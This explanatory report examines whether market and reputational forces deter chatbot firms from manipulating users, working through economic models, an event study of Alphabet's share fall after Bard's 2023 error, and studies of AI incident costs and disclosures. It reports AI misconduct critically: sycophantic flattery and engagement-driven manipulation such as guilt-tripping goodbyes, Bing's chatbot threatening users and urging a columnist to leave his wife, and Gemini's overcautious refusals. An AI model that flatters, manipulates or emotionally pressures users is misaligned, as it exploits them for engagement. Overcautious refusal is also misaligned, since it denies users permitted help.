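# Market incentives to restrain manipulative AI, and what errors and scandals cost the companies

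## When a company gains or loses by manipulating its users

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, runs on a large language model, which learns from a vast body of text how to continue a piece of writing and is then trained further to act as an assistant. People ask chatbots about homework, lab results and computer code, and some talk to them for company. The firm that sells a chatbot decides how it behaves, and in some of those decisions, what would earn the firm more is worse for its users. For example, a chatbot that flatters people or makes it awkward to stop chatting may bring them back more often than one that gives unwelcome advice and lets them leave.

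An old argument in economics holds that the market discourages firms from treating customers badly, because the damage to a firm's reputation costs it more than the bad treatment earned. Economists developed this argument around 1980, using examples such as hamburgers and washing machines. It applies only partly to chatbots, mainly because users may not realize that a chatbot has manipulated them, whereas people can tell when a hamburger is bad.

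### Errors, scandals and manipulation

A factual error is a false statement that outsiders can check. When Google's chatbot Bard made one in its own publicity in February 2023, anyone with a search engine could confirm it. Such errors earn a company nothing, so it wants them gone about as much as its users do, but limited skill and the cost of checking hold it back.

A scandal is conduct that angers the public, including people who have never used the product. A leak of private conversations would be an example. The company may have saved money through the carelessness that led to the leak, but once there is a scandal, the conduct is public, and the remaining uncertainty is how many customers will leave and what regulators will do.

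Manipulation here means influencing people for the company's benefit by exploiting their emotions or blind spots instead of giving them reasons. Unlike an error, it can make money for as long as it lasts, which can be a long time because users may never notice it. For example, someone who stays another half hour because the chatbot sounded hurt may remember a pleasant evening. The company starts to lose from the manipulation only if a journalist or researcher exposes it and it becomes a scandal.

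Two forms of manipulation come up repeatedly. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For example, it might call a user's business plan brilliant despite an obvious flaw. A dark pattern is a design feature that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a subscription that takes one tap to start and six screens to cancel.

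A company can end up manipulating its users without anyone planning it. Software companies often decide on changes by A/B test, giving different versions of a product to random groups of users and comparing what they do. If the more flattering version brings more people back, a company that tracks return visits will tend to adopt it. The flattery can be obvious enough for users to notice, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, but a milder version of that update might have stayed.

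### What engagement is worth

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by time spent, messages sent or days they return. Retention is the share of users who keep coming back, and churn is the share who leave. These numbers matter to a chatbot company because it earns most of its consumer income after a user's first visit. Subscribers have to renew, and advertisers pay only for people who see their adverts.

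In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, listed the company's sources of income as subscriptions, a free tier supported by advertising and commerce, and usage fees from developers. She wrote that as the systems move "from novelty to habit", use becomes deeper and more persistent, and that this predictability strengthens the company's economics. Annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Hess reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026) that ChatGPT had close to 1 billion weekly users in July 2026. At that size, a change that keeps one more user in a hundred keeps about ten million more people.

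Other companies describe the same dependence to their investors. MiniMax makes Talkie, a companion app, which is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant. In its 2025 listing document, MiniMax reported that its consumer products earn money from premium subscriptions, in-app purchases and online marketing. Meta lists losing users, lower engagement and its reliance on advertising among the risks to its financial results.

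In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly rather than how long they stay. The distinction is real because the company pays for the computing power behind each reply, so a subscriber on a flat fee who gets a quick answer and renews is a better customer than one who chats for hours. Advertising weakens this incentive, since more messages make room for more adverts. But a count of returning users doesn't show whether they came back because the chatbot helped them or because it told them they were right.

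Outsiders can't easily measure how much manipulative behaviour adds to engagement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) labelled messages in the logs of people who had long and troubled exchanges with chatbots, some running to tens of thousands of messages, and estimated how much longer a conversation went on after each kind of message. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience were also associated with longer conversations. This is only a correlation, and a user who is already attached will both write romantic messages and stay longer. The companies are the ones in a position to run the randomised comparison that would settle the matter.

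### Reputation as a bond

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) used a deliberately simple model to study what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises. In the model, buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, and managers care only about wealth. A firm can therefore sell a low-quality product at the high-quality price and keep the difference. But every buyer then learns of it at no cost and never trusts the firm again.

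In Klein and Leffler's paper, the threat of losing future sales is not enough to keep a firm honest under perfect competition. The price only just covers the cost of good quality, so a firm earns nothing extra on future sales by being honest. It loses nothing when those sales vanish, so it always cheats. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality, and the good version disappears from the market. A firm stays honest only if the price is far enough above cost that the future profits it would forfeit, discounted to their present value, exceed the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler call the extra that buyers pay a kind of "protection money".

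Those profits attract rival firms, which compete by spending on things that are worth little without a good name, such as signs and advertising. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral that customers can make a firm forfeit by leaving.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached a similar result from the seller's temptation to cut quality before buyers catch on. An earlier version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives the reasoning in a form that is easy to follow. Let c be the cost of making a good product, c₀ the cost of the worst product that anyone may sell, and r the interest rate for one period. A seller who "milks" its reputation earns the price minus c₀, once, and leaves the market. A seller who stays honest earns the price minus c in this period and in every later one. The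 two strategies are worth the same when

price = c + r × (c − c₀)

If high quality costs $10 to provide (c), low quality costs $6 (c₀) and the interest rate (r) is 5% per period, the price has to be $10.20. At that price, a company that milks its reputation by selling low quality as high makes $4.20 once. A company that keeps quality high makes 20 cents now and in every future period, which is also worth $4.20 today.

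Shapiro notes that some attributes, including safety features, are hard to detect even after purchase. If buyers discover the true quality only some of the time, r in the formula has to be divided by the chance that they do. A one-in-ten chance raises the 20-cent premium to $2. A legal minimum standard that raises c₀ from $6 to $8 lowers the original premium to 10 cents, because companies gain less by cutting quality. Shapiro adds that the standard also removes cheap products that some people would have liked to buy.

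Many chatbot users pay nothing, so the premium is whatever the company expects to earn from them later through adverts or a subscription. Klein and Leffler observe that a firm whose customers expect it to grow needs a smaller premium to stay honest, since more of its profit lies ahead. The leading chatbot companies fit that description fairly well. A start-up about to run out of money is in the opposite position, because in their model no premium will keep a firm honest in its last period, when it has no future sales to lose.

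Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, gives some reason for optimism. He found that better firms end up with more customers, even when customers judge quality imperfectly after use, because fewer leave dissatisfied. But this requires that bad quality tend to cause dissatisfaction, and flattery breaks that link, because the user with the hopeless business plan leaves happy.

### A simple version of the calculation

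Suppose a manipulative design brings a company G dollars of extra profit a year. Each year there is a chance p that someone exposes the design and that the blame lands on the company. Exposure then costs the company L, the profit on the business it loses, and F, its fines, damages and legal fees. L is the reputational penalty: the loss that comes from customers, investors or partners trusting the company less. Restraint pays when

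G < p × (L + F)

Suppose a hypothetical company has G = $40 million, L = $300 million and F = $100 million. Exposure would cost it $400 million, ten times what the design earns in a year, so restraint is more profitable only if p is above 10%. At exactly 10%, the company can expect about ten years of gains before exposure, a total of $400 million, which equals the loss. At 5%, it can expect twenty years of gains, or $800 million, so manipulation is more profitable. The threshold would be 40% if the company risked only legal penalties, and about 13% if it risked only losing customers.

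Economists who study law enforcement normally divide a penalty by the chance that it will be imposed. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on AI in markets for expert advice, cites Becker (1968) for this method and reports Craswell's (1999) qualification that the simple calculation holds only if the chance of punishment does not vary with the circumstances. For chatbots it probably does vary, because gross flattery is easier to catch than mild flattery. A company that does this calculation may therefore conclude that it should manipulate more gently rather than stop.

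L and F are also hard to separate in practice. SpaceX, which bought the chatbot maker xAI in February 2026, warned investors in its prospectus that adverse judgments could bring financial costs and reputational harm, and that even the opening of a government inquiry could hurt its share price. A lawsuit may also raise p, since a court can order a company to hand over its internal tests.

### Four conditions

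For p to be large, users, or someone acting for them, must be able to see the fault and tell which firm is to blame. For L to be large, users must dislike what they see and have an alternative to switch to.

The invented company shows how these combine. Suppose there is a 25% chance each year that somebody spots the design, and a 40% chance that the blame then lands on the company, so p is 10%. Suppose also that its users represent $1 billion of future profit, that 60% of this comes from people who would mind, and that half of those people could leave, so L is $300 million. The company now exactly breaks even, and a fall in any of the four fractions makes manipulation profitable. If nobody sees the fault, or nobody can trace it to a firm, p is zero and the courts have no basis for acting either. If users see it but don't mind, or mind but stay, L is zero but F remains, and the break-even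 value of p returns to 40%.

Some users do notice the fault. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many of those who discussed sycophancy believed it was a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged, while others blamed the training process or the users themselves. People who discuss sycophancy have already noticed it, so the finding doesn't show how many have not. In the interviews for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), one participant complained that every chat ended with a series of questions, as on social media. Another had begun to drift away from character chatbot platforms after learning about their manipulative goodbyes. This is the mechanism the economists describe, but it worked only after the user learned about the tactic.

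Manipulation may not drive users away. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models an emotional-support chatbot that knows how a user is feeling and can misreport it. Suppose the user feels bad on 20% of days and finds a chat worthwhile only when the chance of feeling bad is at least 50%. Left alone, this user never opens the app. If the chatbot says "you seem low" on every bad day, and on just enough good days to keep that message right half the time, the user chats on 40% of days. The user's expected benefit is the same as before. A user who worked out the scheme would have no material reason to quit, though many people would resent it, which the model doesn't account for.

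Blame is easiest to assign when one company both makes the model and sells the app. Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know who made what they bought, and note that otherwise one firm's poor quality hurts the whole industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the point to advanced AI, saying that where companies share a reputation, the careless ones can benefit from the good reputation of the careful ones. Many apps run on a model that another company supplies, which makes blame harder to assign. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) even assumes that the supplier suffers no direct reputational loss, because responsibility is so hard to assign between it and the firms that build on its model.

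Switching to a rival chatbot helps a user only if the rival behaves better. If every popular chatbot flatters, an annoyed user gains nothing by switching. Leaving is also harder when a chatbot has stored months of the user's history, and harder still when the user has grown fond of a character that no competitor offers.

The cases since 2023 meet these conditions to different degrees. Anyone could see Bard's mistake and knew it was Google's, but someone who stays on a companion app for a long time may never find out what kept them there.

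## The Bard error of February 2023 and Alphabet's share price

Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after Google's new chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. This is the standard example of a chatbot error that cost its maker money. Olson (2023), in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, attributed the loss to the error in a report for the American broadcaster NPR. But Google also held a disappointing event that day, and Microsoft had launched a rival product the day before. Later errors at both companies suggest that investors worried more about Google's search business than about the wrong answer.

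### From 6 to 9 February

OpenAI, backed mainly by Microsoft, had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had a comparable language model, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public. According to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*, Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, told employees that moving too quickly would be a major "reputational risk" because Google was so much larger than OpenAI. Concern for its reputation therefore held Google back, at least for a time, but by January 2023 the company was telling employees to speed up work on a competitor to ChatGPT.

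On Monday 6 February, Pichai (2023) announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* and opened it to "trusted testers" ahead of a public release. Google also posted a short clip on Twitter in which a user asked what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. One of Bard's answers was that Webb took the very first pictures of a planet outside our solar system.

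That was wrong. The Very Large Telescope in Chile captured the first such image in 2004, 17 years before Webb launched in 2021 (Bove 2023, *A robot's $100 billion error*). Bard may have garbled a real event, since Webb had recently taken its own first picture of a planet around another star. When UC Santa Cruz (2022) announced that picture, it noted that the Hubble telescope had taken some earlier. Newser's *Google's AI Chatbot Delivers Wrong Answer in Demo* reported that Bruce Macintosh, one of the astronomers who worked on the Webb picture, was among those who corrected Bard on Twitter. He had photographed a planet around another star 14 years before Webb's launch.

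On Tuesday 7 February Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology built in. Bard's wrong answer had been online since the day before, but investors liked both companies' plans. Gilbert's *US close* lists Microsoft's share up 4.2% at $267.56 and Alphabet's class A share up 4.6% at $107.64.

Reuters reported the error on Wednesday, shortly before Google presented Bard at an event in Paris. MarketBeat's *Did the Market Overreact to Google's Bard AI Presentation?* describes an event with very few demonstrations of Bard and a presenter who could not find the phone needed for one of them. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% during the day, on nearly three times their normal trading volume, according to The EastAfrican's *Alphabet shares dive after Google's chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023), a reprint of the Reuters story. They closed at $99.37, down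 7.7%, and fell to $95.01 on Thursday.

### How much of the fall belonged to Alphabet

Shares rise and fall together, so part of any day's movement has nothing to do with the company. An event study tries to remove that part. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe the usual procedure. The analyst takes a period of ordinary trading and estimates how far the share tends to move when the market moves. This sensitivity is the share's beta. With a beta of 1.09, the share falls by 1.09% on average when the market falls by 1%. Multiplying beta by the market's return on the day of the news gives a predicted return, and subtracting that from the actual return leaves the abnormal return:

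abnormal return = actual return − (beta × market return)

A full study also includes the share's average daily drift, which is close to zero.

UConn's *Alphabet One Pager* (2023) put Alphabet's beta at 1.09 that April. For the market, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, will do. It closed at 4,164.00 on Tuesday and at 4,117.86 on Wednesday, when, as Valetkevitch (2023), in *Wall St falls after recent strong gains; Alphabet shares sink*, reported, officials of the Federal Reserve were warning of further interest rate rises. That is a fall of 1.1%, so the predicted return for Alphabet was 1.09 × −1.1%, or −1.2%. The actual return was −7.7%, which leaves an abnormal return of −6.5%. The same calculation for the days on either side gives:

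| Day | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Predicted | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 February | +4.6% | +1.3% | +1.4% | +3.2% |
| Wednesday 8 February | −7.7% | −1.1% | −1.2% | −6.5% |
| Thursday 9 February | −4.4% | −0.9% | −1.0% | −3.4% |

Alphabet had about 12.8 billion shares of all classes at the end of January. With every share valued at the class A price, Wednesday's fall took roughly $106 billion off the company's value. About $17 billion of that was the loss expected from the market's decline that day, and the other $89 billion was abnormal.

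The beta used here was published two months after the event, whereas a proper study would estimate it from trading before the event. But the result depends only a little on the beta. A beta of 0.8 would give an abnormal return of −6.8%, and a beta of 1.4 would give −6.1%.

The choice of index can matter more, because news about one company may also move the index. Johannesson and colleagues call this a spillover. Their example is Intel, whose announcement of manufacturing delays in 2020 raised the share price of its rival AMD. That rise lifts any index containing AMD, which makes Intel's abnormal loss look too large. In Alphabet's case, the main distortion makes the abnormal loss look too small. Alphabet made up roughly 3.5% of the S&P 500, so its own fall caused about a quarter of the index's fall that day. Taking Alphabet out of the index changes the abnormal return from −6.5% to about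 −6.7%. A narrower benchmark would have distorted the result much more. The communication services sector fell 4.1%, which would leave only 3.6 percentage points of Alphabet's fall to explain, but Alphabet is such a large part of that sector that it would partly be compared with itself.

The last step is to check whether chance could explain a movement this large. Suppose the part of Alphabet's daily return that the market does not explain typically varies by about 1.5%, which is plausible for a large technology company in those years. Then −6.5% is more than four times the usual variation. Something about Alphabet clearly changed investors' minds on 8 February, though this method can't show what.

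### One wrong answer or a threat to search

An event study works best when only one piece of news arrives. On 8 February, the day after Microsoft unveiled its new Bing, investors learned that Bard had made a mistake and that Google had little to show in Paris. The abnormal return combines their reactions to all three. Analysts can sometimes separate such reactions using minute-by-minute prices, but the report of the error and the Paris event came too close together for that to help much.

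Almost half of Wednesday's abnormal fall only reversed Alphabet's gain on Tuesday, when investors were excited about its plans for AI. The shares had another abnormal fall, of 3.4%, on Thursday, without any new error from Bard. NBC Bay Area attributed that day's fall to worries about competition in AI. Journalists' explanations of daily price movements are often guesswork, and some investors may simply have been slow to react to the error. Still, a second day of selling fits growing worry about Microsoft better than it fits a reaction to Bard's mistake.

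The size of the loss supports the same conclusion. Bard had no paying customers and was not yet open to the public, so Google had almost no users to lose. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023) compared Wednesday's fall with the 2.8% that Alphabet had lost after its latest earnings came in below expectations. Wednesday's fall was more than twice as large, and it seems unlikely that a mistake about a telescope mattered that much more to investors than disappointing profits.

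A threat to Google's search engine could easily reduce Alphabet's value by that much. According to The Conversation, search and related markets brought in about 70% of Google's revenue. If they also made up 70% of Alphabet's value, the company's value would fall by 6.5% if investors came to see a total loss of that business as only about nine percentage points more likely. An exaggerated fear of competition from Microsoft would be enough to raise their estimate that far.

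The error may still have contributed to that fear. The Conversation argued that a mistake by Bard was no problem in itself, since ChatGPT was known to make them too, but that a company unable to produce a convincing launch advertisement might also be unable to defend its search business. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, told Reuters that Google had been scrambling to catch up and had rushed its announcement. On this view, the error could have caused a good part of the fall because it was evidence about Google's competence, even though no investor cared about the astronomy. In that case, the $89 billion is not what a wrong answer would cost any company, because investors would have learned much less from the same mistake by a company whose main business was safe.

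### The recovery

Alphabet's shares closed at $94.57 on Friday 10 February and were still near $94 a week later. They had recovered by mid-April, when a University of Iowa report (2023) dated 17 April listed a price of $108.87. That was slightly above the last close before the fall, although the S&P 500 had dropped a little over the same period.

Alphabet's share price then jumped in May, when Google presented new AI tools at its developer conference, including a more conversational search engine, and made Bard more widely available. Wittenstein (2023), in *Alphabet defies its doubters and adds $115 billion in value*, reported that the shares rose 12% within a week, adding $160 billion to the company's value. They caught up with the shares of other big technology companies, which they had trailed because investors feared Alphabet was losing the race in AI. Alphabet's shares gained 57% in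 2023.

Alphabet's later share prices can't establish that investors forgave the error, because unexplained movements add up over time. If these movements vary by 1.5% on a typical day, they vary by about 10% over the 46 trading days to mid-April, which is more than the whole abnormal loss on 8 February. The jump in May is better evidence because it closely followed specific news about new products, and it more than made up for the February loss.

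Google's response to the error was modest. A spokesperson said that it showed the importance of rigorous testing and pointed to the trusted tester programme, which would combine outside feedback with Google's own tests. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, lists this programme as the longer-term change that followed the error. But Pichai had announced it on the Monday, before Reuters reported the mistake, so the fall in the share price can't have prompted it. Bard's mistake cost no customer anything, unlike an Air Canada chatbot error that the study also covers. That chatbot told a traveller that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

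### Microsoft's errors in the same month

Microsoft's demonstration of Bing also contained errors, so Microsoft should have suffered too if investors had been punishing wrong answers. At the launch on 7 February, the company showed Bing summarising a financial report from the clothing retailer Gap, and MarketBeat contrasted the demonstration favourably with Google's event. About a week later, an independent researcher, Dmitri Brereton, checked the summary against the original. Bing had given Gap's operating margin as 5.9%, a figure that appears nowhere in the report, instead of 4.6%. Brereton found more mistakes in the same summary and elsewhere in the demonstration.

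These errors were arguably worse than Bard's, since people act on financial figures, and they came from a product that Microsoft was already letting some of the public try. Yet as the findings spread through the press on 14 February, Microsoft's share price rose slightly while the wider market barely moved. Investors had already learned from Bard that chatbots make things up, so Bing's mistakes surprised them less. Microsoft also had much less to lose. Search made up only about 6% of its revenue, according to The Conversation, and any users it won from Google were a gain.

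Users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot then published long conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. On 16 February the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a two-hour exchange in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft's share price fell 2.7% that day and 1.6% the next. But new inflation figures had unsettled investors, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 1.8% and 0.6% on the same two days. Microsoft therefore fell about 2 percentage points more than the index over the two days, which is within the normal range for such a share.

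The year-to-date returns in the University of Maryland's *2023 YTD Percentage Returns of 5 Largest U.S. Stocks (Saturday, February 18)* (2023) show that from the close on 7 February to the close on 17 February, Alphabet fell about 12%, Microsoft about 3.5% and the S&P 500 about 2%. Microsoft's shares fell far less than Alphabet's even though Microsoft had published false figures and released a chatbot that told a user to leave his wife.

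On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, explaining that very long sessions confused the chatbot. The company began to relax the limits within days. The bad press seems to have been reason enough to act, even without a large fall in the share price.

### Gemini's images and AI Overviews

By February 2024 Google had renamed Bard as Gemini and added the ability to generate images of people. Users found that it produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google paused the feature on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, said Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google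 intended.

Alphabet's shares held steady through the end of that week, then fell 4.4% on Monday 26 February. The S&P 500 fell 0.4%, so with the same beta as before, the abnormal return was about −4.0%. After the Bard fall, this is the clearest sign in these episodes that investors reacted to a chatbot's failure. The timing makes it harder to interpret, because the pictures had already been in the news for days. Over the weekend, Google had faced more criticism, much of it alleging political bias, and renewed doubts about whether it could keep up in AI.

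Alphabet's share price kept falling and reached its 2024 low, $131.40, on 6 March, according to ConvexTrade's *Alphabet (GOOGL) in 2024*. By the end of the month it had risen to $150.93, well above its level before the fall, helped by reports that Apple might put Gemini on the iPhone.

This was the biggest sacrifice either company made in these episodes, since Gemini went without pictures of people for about six months. But ridicule alone had led Google to pause the feature, two trading days before its share price fell. Investors' displeasure may have played a larger part on 27 February, when Pichai told staff that the results were unacceptable and promised better checks before launches.

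Google's most widely seen mistakes came after 14 May 2024, when it began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above the ordinary search results of users across the United States. Within days people were sharing examples in which the feature recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, an idea from an old Reddit joke, or eating a small rock every day, which came from a satirical website. These errors appeared in Google's main product and someone might have followed the advice, whereas Bard's error had appeared in an advertisement for a product that few people could use.

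Alphabet's share price rose 5.3% in May and 5.2% in June, according to ConvexTrade, although a simple theory in which wrong answers cost money would predict the largest fall of all. Monthly figures can hide a bad day or two, and the share price ended May 3% below its high for the month, but it passed that high in June. Google said on 30 May that it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, such as relying less on satire and forum posts and showing fewer summaries where they had proved unhelpful. It kept the feature and extended it to more than 100 countries later that year.

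### What investors were afraid of

Four episodes and one advertisement are too few for firm conclusions, and they differ in several ways. Still, the size of the falls didn't match the severity of the errors. Neither dangerous advice in Google's main product nor false financial figures in Bing had a visible lasting effect on share prices. The two large falls came when a failure coincided with doubts about Google's place in the AI race. In these cases, investors' fear that Google was falling behind explains the falls better than their dislike of errors does. Studies of many incidents can test this more systematically.

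That fear both helps and hurts users. It gives a company reason to check its advertisements, but also to release products quickly, and haste was part of the reason for the Bard error. Google had held its technology back partly to protect its reputation. Investors then lowered the company's value when it seemed late and raised it by $160 billion when it released more AI products.

The episode is weak evidence of how investors would respond to manipulation, because manipulation, unlike an error, can make a company money. On 8 February investors were asking whether people would keep using Google, and they would have been reassured if Bard had been good at retaining its users.

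The Bing conversations come closest to manipulation, because the chatbot put emotional pressure on a user. But it did so openly and to no one's benefit, and Microsoft could shorten conversations at little cost because its income did not depend on long chats.

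## What AI failures cost listed companies across many incidents

Investors learned of Bard's wrong answer at the same time as news about Microsoft and about Google's own plans, so nobody can say exactly how much of Alphabet's loss it caused. Averaging over many incidents partly solves this problem. Unrelated news raises some companies' share prices and lowers others', so its effects mostly cancel out in a large enough sample, leaving the typical effect of an AI failure on a company's value.

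### Share prices after AI failures

In *Are companies better off with AI?* (2024), Song, Deng and Wang ran an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small firms' shares fell further than large firms', and recent failures reduced value more than older ones. Failures of accuracy cost the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

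A sample of 120 cases is large enough to detect quite small effects. If the unexplained part of a share's daily return typically varies by 1.5%, as in the Bard calculation, it varies by about 2.6% over three days. The average of 120 unrelated cases then varies by 2.6% divided by the square root of 120, or 0.24%. An average fall of half a percent would be twice that, which is roughly the conventional threshold for ruling out chance. Comparing types of failure is harder, because with 30 cases of each type, the gap between two types would have to exceed about 1.3 percentage points to pass the same test. The ranking of the four types is therefore less certain than the finding that failures lower share prices.

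The result for small firms matters because some of the best-known chatbots belong to the world's largest companies. A $50 million loss is 5% of the market value of a $1 billion company, but only 0.0025% of the value of a $2 trillion company, which is too small for any event study to detect. A steady share price at Alphabet or Microsoft therefore doesn't prove that a failure cost nothing.

It is less clear why recent failures did more damage. Investors reacted mildly to Bing's errors in February 2023, which suggested that they get used to chatbots' mistakes and that later failures would do less damage. Perhaps companies came to depend more on AI, so that a failure threatened more of their profits.

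In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) reported a far larger loss. The five American firms they studied had an average cumulative abnormal return (the sum of abnormal returns over several days) of −21.04%, more than three times Alphabet's abnormal loss on 8 February. They also found that the wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days.

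The 21% average covers only five firms, so one company could account for most of it. If four of them had lost 3% each and the fifth 93%, the average would be the same, and a standard test could not distinguish it from zero. Bank shares also collapse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as bad loans or a run by depositors, and one such coincidence is enough to distort an average of five. Durongkadej and colleagues found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without them. The incidents may have weakened the firms, but struggling firms may also take less care with their software. The 21% figure is therefore a poor guide to what an AI failure would cost another bank, and an even worse one for a chatbot company.

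### How corrections changed the results for cyberattacks

Researchers have run event studies of cyberattacks for more than twenty years, and most concluded that attacks reduce the value of the companies they hit. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues checked that conclusion in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024). They filtered 106,248 news headlines about cybercrime to find incidents at North American listed companies between 2012 and 2022, and measured abnormal returns for 119 firms over the three days around each incident.

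The average abnormal return was −0.89%, and the losses totaled $277 billion over the period. By the usual calculation, there was less than a 1% chance of an average return that extreme if attacks had no effect. But that calculation assumes that each incident is independent evidence and that share prices are no more volatile around an incident than at other times, and either assumption can be wrong.

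Similar companies' shares tend to move together even after an analyst removes the general market movement. If several technology companies suffer attacks in the same week and bad news about technology spending arrives, all of them fall, and the analyst counts one shock several times. A correction published by Kolari and Pynnönen in 2010 deals with this. Let t be the average abnormal return divided by its usual variation, n the number of incidents and r the average correlation between the companies' abnormal returns. Then

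corrected t = t × √((1 − r) / (1 + (n − 1) × r))

With 120 incidents and a correlation of just 0.02, a t of 3, which looks conclusive, shrinks to 1.6, which doesn't.

News also makes share prices more volatile. An analyst who judges falls against the volatility of calm days will therefore find too many of them statistically significant. If volatility doubles around the incidents, a t-statistic of 3 based on calm days should be 1.5, even without shared shocks.

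After Celeny and colleagues corrected for both problems, the estimated average loss was 0.89%, which was no longer statistically significant. Attacks may well cost companies something, but the estimated loss could also be due to chance. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a newer version of the paper by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, has the same result.

Data breaches did stand out, costing companies 1.3% on average, or $1.9 billion, and firms in the health sector lost 5.2%. The researchers found no clear effect of ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. But they compared many subgroups, so some of these results may look significant only by chance. The result for data breaches is more believable because a 2003 study had already found that investors punished breaches of confidential data and largely ignored other attacks.

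The abstracts of the two AI studies mention neither correction. If Song and colleagues left them out, their overall result could weaken in the same way. How much it would weaken depends mainly on how close together the incidents happened, because incidents years apart share few shocks. AI incidents tend to cluster, since they have multiplied in recent years and often involve the same few technology companies. The effect on firm value is therefore best treated as likely but unproven, and the order of the four types as tentative.

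### What companies told their investors

Securities filings give a different kind of evidence about what AI failures cost. Companies listed in the United States must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so a company that expects a certain kind of harm to cost it serious money has a legal reason to mention it in its annual report. A company that never mentions the harm may not expect it to cost much.

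*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared such disclosures with 9,001 AI incidents since 2016, drawn from three public databases. The disclosures came from 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. A language model sorted both the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations or false information. Its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

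For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had already disclosed a risk of that type. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet had not disclosed that type of risk and didn't add it afterwards.

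Filings from both before and after the incident were available for 1,901 incidents:

| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents therefore involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose either before or after the incident. Companies disclosed the risk behind 67% of system failures (errors, unreliable performance and security weaknesses), but behind only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news and the concentration of power.

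Companies might write more about technical risks in general, so the researchers tested how often disclosures would match incidents by chance. They shuffled the risk types at random among each company's incidents in the same year, 1,000 times. By chance, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. They actually did so for 62% and 1%. The gap also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had disclosed the risk in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

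The matching favors the companies, because a single vague sentence about AI errors counts as disclosure of every later error. Two coders checked 94 matches and agreed in 89 of them that the company's warning described the harm that occurred, but almost half of those 89 relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Even if mentioning any AI harm had counted as disclosing all AI harms, 26% of the incidents would have remained undisclosed.

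Disclosure has improved in most areas. The share of incidents whose risk the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that affect whole groups, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then. For social system harms, it hardly changed and has been 96% since 2024.

Companies rarely changed their risk disclosures in response to incidents. Where a company had already disclosed the risk, it usually left the passage as it was or edited it without adding anything about that risk. Only 1% of the 1,901 incidents led to a revision that referred to the product, technology or harm involved. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) traced 307 incidents at 21 companies through the following year's filings. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, they found that companies had disclosed the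 specific incident in 1.3% of cases.

Vague warnings are also common in Britain. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, examined 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed there. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained anything substantive about it. Seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed actual harm.

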